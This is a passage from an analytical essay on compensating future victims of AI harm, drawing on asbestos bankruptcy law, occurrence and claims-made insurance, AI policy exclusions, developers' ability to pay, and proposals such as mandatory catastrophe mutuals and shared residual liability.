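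Bestwall's bankruptcy has lasted longer because the Fourth Circuit makes dismissal much harder. Claimants must prove both that the company filed in bad faith and that its attempt to reorganize is futile. In August 2025 the court also rejected an argument that federal courts lack jurisdiction over a solvent company's bankruptcy, though it did not rule on the two-step itself. Its judges voted 8 to 6 against rehearing the case, with King (2025) dissenting. On June 1, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear it, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Passes on Georgia-Pacific Unit 'Two-Step' Bankruptcy* (2026).

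In February, a group of mesothelioma patients asked for an independent trustee to take over the case, saying Bestwall had shown "zero interest" in agreeing on a plan (Bloomberg Law, *Bestwall Asbestos Claimants Move to Appoint Bankruptcy Trustee*, 2026). Before the bankruptcy judge ruled, Bestwall's chief legal officer admitted that the company was exploring more bankruptcy filings but denied that it would abandon this one (Law360, *Asbestos Spinoff Battles Bid For Trustee Takeover In Ch. 11*). The judge refused the patients' request in August (Weston, *North Carolina corporate legal battle takes significant turn for families*, 2026).

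Congress could end the disagreement between the appeals courts. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), a bipartisan group of senators has proposed a bill that would require courts to presume bad faith when a company files for bankruptcy after such a division. The bill would also bar judges from halting suits against a solvent parent.

### Bankruptcy law without §524(g)

No AI developer is known to have tried a Texas two-step. Most writers who compare AI with asbestos have not discussed bankruptcy law, so applying these cases to AI requires inference.

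An AI developer could not use §524(g), because it covers only asbestos. *The Mass Tort Claimants Bargain* (2024) notes that no other section of the bankruptcy code deals explicitly with mass torts. A developer could still propose a trust in an ordinary Chapter 11 case. *Future Claimant Trusts and "Channeling Injunctions" to Resolve Mass Tort Environmental Liability* (Green, Patton and Harron, 2018) describes one that lawyers adapted from the asbestos model for victims of environmental contamination.

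*Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024) makes such a trust harder to fund. Purdue sold the opioid OxyContin, and its owners, the Sackler family, offered up to $6 billion toward a plan that would have prevented opioid victims from suing them. The Supreme Court held that a Chapter 11 plan cannot release claims against people who are not bankrupt unless the claimants consent. It recognized that Congress had made an exception for asbestos. Bankruptcy judges are still working out the consequences, according to Law360's *Purdue, Ch. 15 Top Of Judges' Minds At ABI Event*.

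In an AI case, the parties with money might be investors, a cloud company that ran the model, or executives such as Sam Altman, whom Florida wants to hold personally liable. Since a bankruptcy plan could not protect them from claimants who refused to agree, they would have less reason to contribute. But those claimants could still sue them, and a successful suit might bring in more than a contribution.

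The ruling also makes a two-step less attractive to an AI company, which could not count on the permanent injunction that Georgia-Pacific is seeking. The company might still get several years without lawsuits, and people who need money quickly might settle for less during that time. The Fourth Circuit observed that nothing limits the maneuver to asbestos, and a 3M subsidiary tried something close to it with claims over defective earplugs before a judge dismissed its case in 2023.

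Future victims could also lose their claims without getting a trust. Revlon, the cosmetics company, completed a Chapter 11 reorganization that created no asbestos trust. People then brought claims over asbestos in its talc. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York ruled that Revlon's plan had discharged their claims, and rejected their argument that only §524(g) could do that.

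The appeal, *In re RML*, is before the Second Circuit, which does not appear to have ruled yet. All 42 claimants developed an asbestos disease after Revlon filed for bankruptcy, according to Mealey's *Talc Asbestos Claimants Decry Absence Of Section 524(g) Measures In Reorganization* (2025), a September 2025 report on their reply brief. The Third Circuit has already approved a plan that dealt with future asbestos claimants without using section 524(g), as Young Conaway's *Will Energy Future Have the Energy for Future Claimants?* explains. If the Revlon ruling stands, a bankrupt AI developer could argue that its plan ends the claims of people who used its chatbot before the filing but discover the harm years later.

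That argument would be weaker against someone whose injury nobody could have anticipated. The law firm Dechert describes a recent dispute over B&W, which filed for bankruptcy in 2000 because of asbestos. A refinery exploded in 2019, allegedly because a pipe joint made by B&W failed after more than 40 years. The court held that the bankruptcy had not discharged the resulting claims. If criminals attack a business in 2040 through a flaw that an AI agent wrote into code today, the business might make the same case, provided the developer still existed.

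### Whether a trust could work for AI

Asbestos forecasters could start from the number of exposed workers and measured rates of disease, and still made large mistakes. A chatbot company has better records of who used its product than any asbestos manufacturer had. But nobody knows what share of those users will suffer lasting harm, or what kind, so a payment percentage would be little more than a guess. A single catastrophe would be easier in this respect, because most victims would know about their losses quickly and a court could divide the money once.

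A judge could appoint a representative for future AI victims, as Lifland did for Manville's future victims before any statute required it, but one representative might not be enough. According to ABI's *§ 524(g)*, the court in the bankruptcy of the talc supplier Imerys required a separate representative for future claimants against an Italian company because it had sold talc internationally and its claimants differed from those of its North American affiliates. An AI developer's victims might include teenagers, businesses with faulty software and people in other countries who had never used the product. Their interests would conflict at least as much as those of the workers in *Amchem*.

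The trust would also need assets that keep their value. Manville could give up asbestos and earn money from other building products for decades, but an AI developer's main product might be the one that caused the harm. Continuing to sell it could create more victims, and withdrawing it could make the company's shares nearly worthless.

Its other assets might not last long either. A model can lose much of its commercial value when competitors release better ones, and selling the weights of a model that had just contributed to a disaster might be dangerous. The developer may rent its chips, or it may have borrowed against them, in which case the lenders would be paid first. Its researchers can leave. The trust might end up with some cash and a claim on the insurers. Vi-Jon, which makes bath products for other companies' brands, has proposed a similar trust for talc claims, with $25 million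 and certain insurance rights, according to Law360's *Bath Product Maker Vi-Jon Hits Ch. 11 With $25M Talc Deal*.

A company like Google could better support a trust because its advertising profits could pay for AI injuries over many years. Those profits could also pay ordinary court judgments, and if the company sought bankruptcy protection anyway, claimants would have the same objection they have to Georgia-Pacific.

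## Insurance and liabilities larger than a developer's assets

### How old policies paid for asbestos

Insurers paid a large part of asbestos compensation under policies they had sold decades before anyone sued. At the time, most businesses bought general liability insurance as occurrence policies, which cover harm that happens during the policy period, no matter when the victim makes the claim. A policy from 1960 could therefore cover a claim made in 1990. The insurer had not expected such claims when it set the premium and could not charge more afterward.

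Some of these policies turned out to be extremely valuable. Those behind the Fibreboard settlement dated from the late 1950s and, according to Fibreboard, put no limit on the total the two insurers might owe. Other companies had lost their policies and hired specialists to search archives for them.

The policies did not make clear when an asbestos injury happens. Suppose a worker inhaled fibers in 1964, his lungs scarred slowly, and a doctor diagnosed asbestosis in 1977. The 1964 insurer would have to pay if the inhalation counted as the injury, but the 1977 insurer would have to pay if only the diagnosis counted.

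Keene, which had made asbestos insulation, faced more than 6,000 lawsuits. It had bought policies from several insurers between 1961 and 1980, and they disagreed about which of them had to cover the claims. In *Keene v. INA* (1981), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the injury continued from the first inhalation until the disease appeared, so every policy in force during that time applied. Keene could choose any one of these policies, and its insurer had to pay the whole claim up to the policy's limit. That insurer could then ask the others to contribute. Keene could not combine the limits of several policies for one victim.

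Courts elsewhere ruled differently. Some counted only the years of exposure or the date the disease appeared, and many divided the cost among all the years of injury, leaving the company to pay for any years when it had no insurance.

Insurers responded by changing their new policies, and by the mid-1980s they routinely excluded asbestos. In 1986 they introduced a claims-made version of the standard general liability policy. It covers claims made during the policy period, usually only for acts after a set date. Most businesses kept occurrence policies for general liability, but claims-made cover became normal for professional mistakes. Neither change affected policies already sold.

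*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) uses asbestos to argue that insurers handle long-tail liability badly. Insurers normally encourage care by raising the premium after a claim, but that has little effect when the claim arrives decades after the mistake. A deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays, is useless if the policyholder no longer exists. Underwriters may also charge too little to win business, knowing that their successors will deal with the claims.

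Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer that did not fund the research. The company has an interest in persuading people that insurance makes AI safer, but the argument about asbestos supports the opposite conclusion.

### A harm in 2027 and a claim in 2040

Suppose an AI system recommends the wrong dose of a drug in 2027 and the drug permanently damages a patient's kidneys. Nobody notices until 2040, when the patient sues the company that made the system. The table shows what four policies would pay, first with no AI exclusion and then if the company's insurers add one in 2030 and keep it.

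| Policy | No AI exclusion | Exclusion from 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Occurrence, 2027 | Pays, up to its 2027 limit | Still pays |
| Claims-made, 2027 | Nothing, because the claim came later | Nothing |
| Occurrence, 2040 | Nothing, because the harm came earlier | Nothing |
| Claims-made, 2040 | Pays, if it reaches back to acts in 2027 | Nothing |

Only the 2027 occurrence policy still applies despite the exclusion, but inflation will have reduced the value of its limit, and the insurer may have failed by 2040. With claims-made cover, the company depends on what insurers are willing to sell in the year the patient sues.

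Harm that continues for years raises the same question as *Keene*, which is how much each year's policy must pay. Suppose a chatbot harms a child's health from 2027 through 2032, a court awards $6 million, and the company has occurrence policies only for 2027, 2028 and 2029. Under *Keene*, the company could choose one of those policies and collect the full amount, if the limit were high enough. A court that divided the cost by year would make the three policies pay a total of $3 million and the company pay the other $3 million. Both results assume that the child suffered a bodily injury, and lost friendships or weaker reasoning might not qualify as one under a general liability policy.

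If an AI agent writes a software flaw today and a criminal exploits it years later, the harm happens in the year of the attack. An older occurrence policy would not cover that harm, and a policy from the year of the attack might exclude AI.

### AI exclusions and Anthropic's filing

Insurers have started to exclude AI much earlier than they excluded asbestos. The Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes the forms that most American insurers use as the basis for their general liability policies. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that ISO introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One of them, form CG4047, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation "arising out of" generative AI. It defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including text, images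 and code.

Lyons expects disputes about what the exclusion covers. If a company uses a chatbot to draft a product's safety instructions and a customer is hurt, the insurer might say the injury arose out of generative AI, while the company blames the employee who approved the draft. An AI camera that checks parts on a production line creates no text or pictures, but an insurer could call its pass-or-fail result a "response". Trout notes that courts tend to read unclear policies in the policyholder's favor.

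The exclusions are optional, so their existence does not show how many policies contain them. Trout saw insurers writing more AI exclusions in 2025, but brokers still expected existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far. In October 2026 Evan Greenberg, chief executive of the large insurer Chubb, said the industry would "ultimately" adopt exclusions, together with separate AI liability insurance. *Chubb CEO Greenberg* (Hemenway, 2026) also quotes him as saying that casualty insurers had not yet contemplated AI liability in their underwriting. His remarks suggest that exclusions were not yet universal.

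Asbestos companies could pay some claims with old insurance policies from insurers that had never considered the danger. If policies routinely exclude harm caused by AI, its victims will not have that source of compensation. A small business that uses AI might have no cover for such harm, which would give an injured person more reason to sue the developer.

Catastrophes are already largely uninsured. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit what the insurer will pay for a single mistake, however many people sue over it.

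When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026, it warned that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). The company also said that its present policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026).

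Companies selling shares have good legal reasons to list every danger they can think of. About 90 of the filing's roughly 300 pages concern risks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), so the warning is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks such an incident is.

Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. In the filing, Anthropic also discloses unlimited indemnities, or promises to cover other parties' losses. OpenAI had at most about $300 million of cover for new AI risks in October 2025, according to Semafor, and that figure was in dispute.

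### Why limited assets weaken the incentive to be careful

Ramakrishnan uses an example to show how being judgment-proof affects decisions about safety. A developer with $5 billion in assets has a model that could cause $200 billion of harm. It can choose among three safety regimes, the cheapest of which would cut the risk of disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. Ramakrishnan leaves out most of the calculations. Under strict liability, the developer would lose only its $5 billion in a disaster, which gives the last column of the table.

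| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm | Developer's expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Moving from the basic regime to the advanced one costs an extra $40 million and prevents $1 billion of expected harm. But the move saves the developer only $25 million, so a developer that cares only about money stays with the basic regime. The comprehensive regime is best for society but costs the developer the most.

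Ramakrishnan prefers negligence here because a careful developer might owe nothing. If courts accepted the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer could pay $50 million for safety and face no liability. The basic regime would cost it $60 million, including its expected loss, so negligence would lead it to choose the safer regime. He adds that a company's lawyers could tell its leaders that better testing offers some protection from ruin, an argument they could not make under strict liability.

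The example also shows that negligence liability can be a weak incentive, although he thinks it too gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime. Even if courts treated anything less as careless, the comprehensive regime would cost the developer $200 million and the basic one $60 million. The developer would need more than $30 billion in assets before the comprehensive regime became its cheapest option. Courts may also misjudge which precautions were reasonable, and real managers care about their reputations and other people's lives as well as the company's assets.

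Ramakrishnan would make negligence easier to prove by letting a jury infer carelessness when a model behaves in an obviously unacceptable way, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide. The developer could still try to show that it had taken reasonable care, so it would have some reason to be careful.

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, first posted in 2024 under a different title, Weil proposes combining strict liability with a new use of punitive damages. A company can't pay for the worst disasters after they happen, so when it causes a smaller accident that it can pay for, Weil wants courts to charge it for having risked the worst ones too. Courts could award these damages even if nobody had acted maliciously or recklessly.

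Under the basic regime in the example above, victims would bear $195 billion of the loss in a disaster. Since the risk of a disaster is 1 percent, their expected loss is $1.95 billion. If the model also had a 50 percent chance of first causing a $10 million accident, punitive damages of $3.9 billion for that accident would add the same $1.95 billion to the developer's expected liability.

This answers the objection about limited assets better than strict liability alone, but it works only if a smaller accident comes first. A judge would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that had not happened. The award in this example would be 390 times the victim's loss, and the U.S. Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation are constitutional.

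### Which developers could pay $20 billion

Trout tested whether developers could pay $20 billion, which is about the most commercial insurers would cover for one company. The figure is not a forecast of the harm AI might do. Trout concluded from mid-2025 figures that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay easily. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, because most of their value lay in software, reputation and employees who could leave. Anthropic might have survived by raising more money, and OpenAI's position was uncertain. xAI was a special case because Elon Musk backed it personally. It has since become part of SpaceX.

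Trout put Anthropic's annual revenue at about $2 billion and its value at about $60 billion. But by October 2026 the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and its revenue for the third quarter alone was $16.8 billion. Anthropic would now pass the test. OpenAI had raised $60 billion by October 2025, according to Semafor, but that total does not show how much it had left.

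Anthropic still could not pay for the $200 billion disaster in Ramakrishnan's example. Mowshowitz reports that it has also promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. If it went bankrupt and broke those contracts, its computing suppliers could claim damages from the same pool of money as injured people, who have no general right to be paid first.

### Arrangements made before any harm

A §524(g) trust divides what remains after a company has already hurt people. Several proposals would instead find the money beforehand.

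Trout wants the government to require the few largest developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single specialized mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders). Each developer would help pay for the others' disasters, so it would have a reason to insist that they take care. The law would stop a developer from meeting the requirement with an insurer it owned alone, since it would then be insuring itself.

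Insurers would find such cover difficult to price. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and that insurers never developed good ways to verify a customer's security. It recommends a federal database of AI incidents, modeled on aviation's. Trout replies that insurers forced to cover catastrophes study how these catastrophes could happen instead of waiting for losses to accumulate.

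A mutual with only a few members also can't spread its risk widely, and one technique for misusing models might work on every member's models. A mutual would suit a sudden disaster much better than harm that takes decades to appear, for the reasons Trout draws from asbestos.

The American nuclear industry has a similar scheme. Private insurers at first did not cover nuclear power plants, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Today each plant must carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors must contribute up to about $160 million for each reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that total, although Congress has committed to considering further compensation. When a court divides the money, it must allow for injuries that may appear later, so future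 claimants have some protection before any company goes bankrupt.

There are far fewer AI companies to share the cost than there are reactors, but some of them are much richer than power plant operators. If five developers each agreed to contribute up to $20 billion, they would provide up to $100 billion in total.

Ben Gil Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) proposes a rule similar to the nuclear industry's second layer, but without the insurance. If one leading developer could not pay for a catastrophe, the others would have to pay the rest. Asbestos companies faced a similar burden when their co-defendants went bankrupt and lawyers pursued the remaining firms, but by then they could no longer influence how anyone had used asbestos. AI developers that knew the rule in advance could share safety research and press a reckless competitor to change, although careful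 companies might still have to pay for one that ignored them.

SB 3444, an Illinois bill that OpenAI supported, would protect developers from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion of property damage. A developer would qualify if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. The Price-Anderson Act also limits liability, but in return it gives victims a fund, which the bill does not. The bill would also remove the incentive that Ramakrishnan hopes negligence liability will create. If the basic regime in his example were careless but not reckless, the developer would owe nothing under any of the three regimes and could save money by choosing the cheapest.
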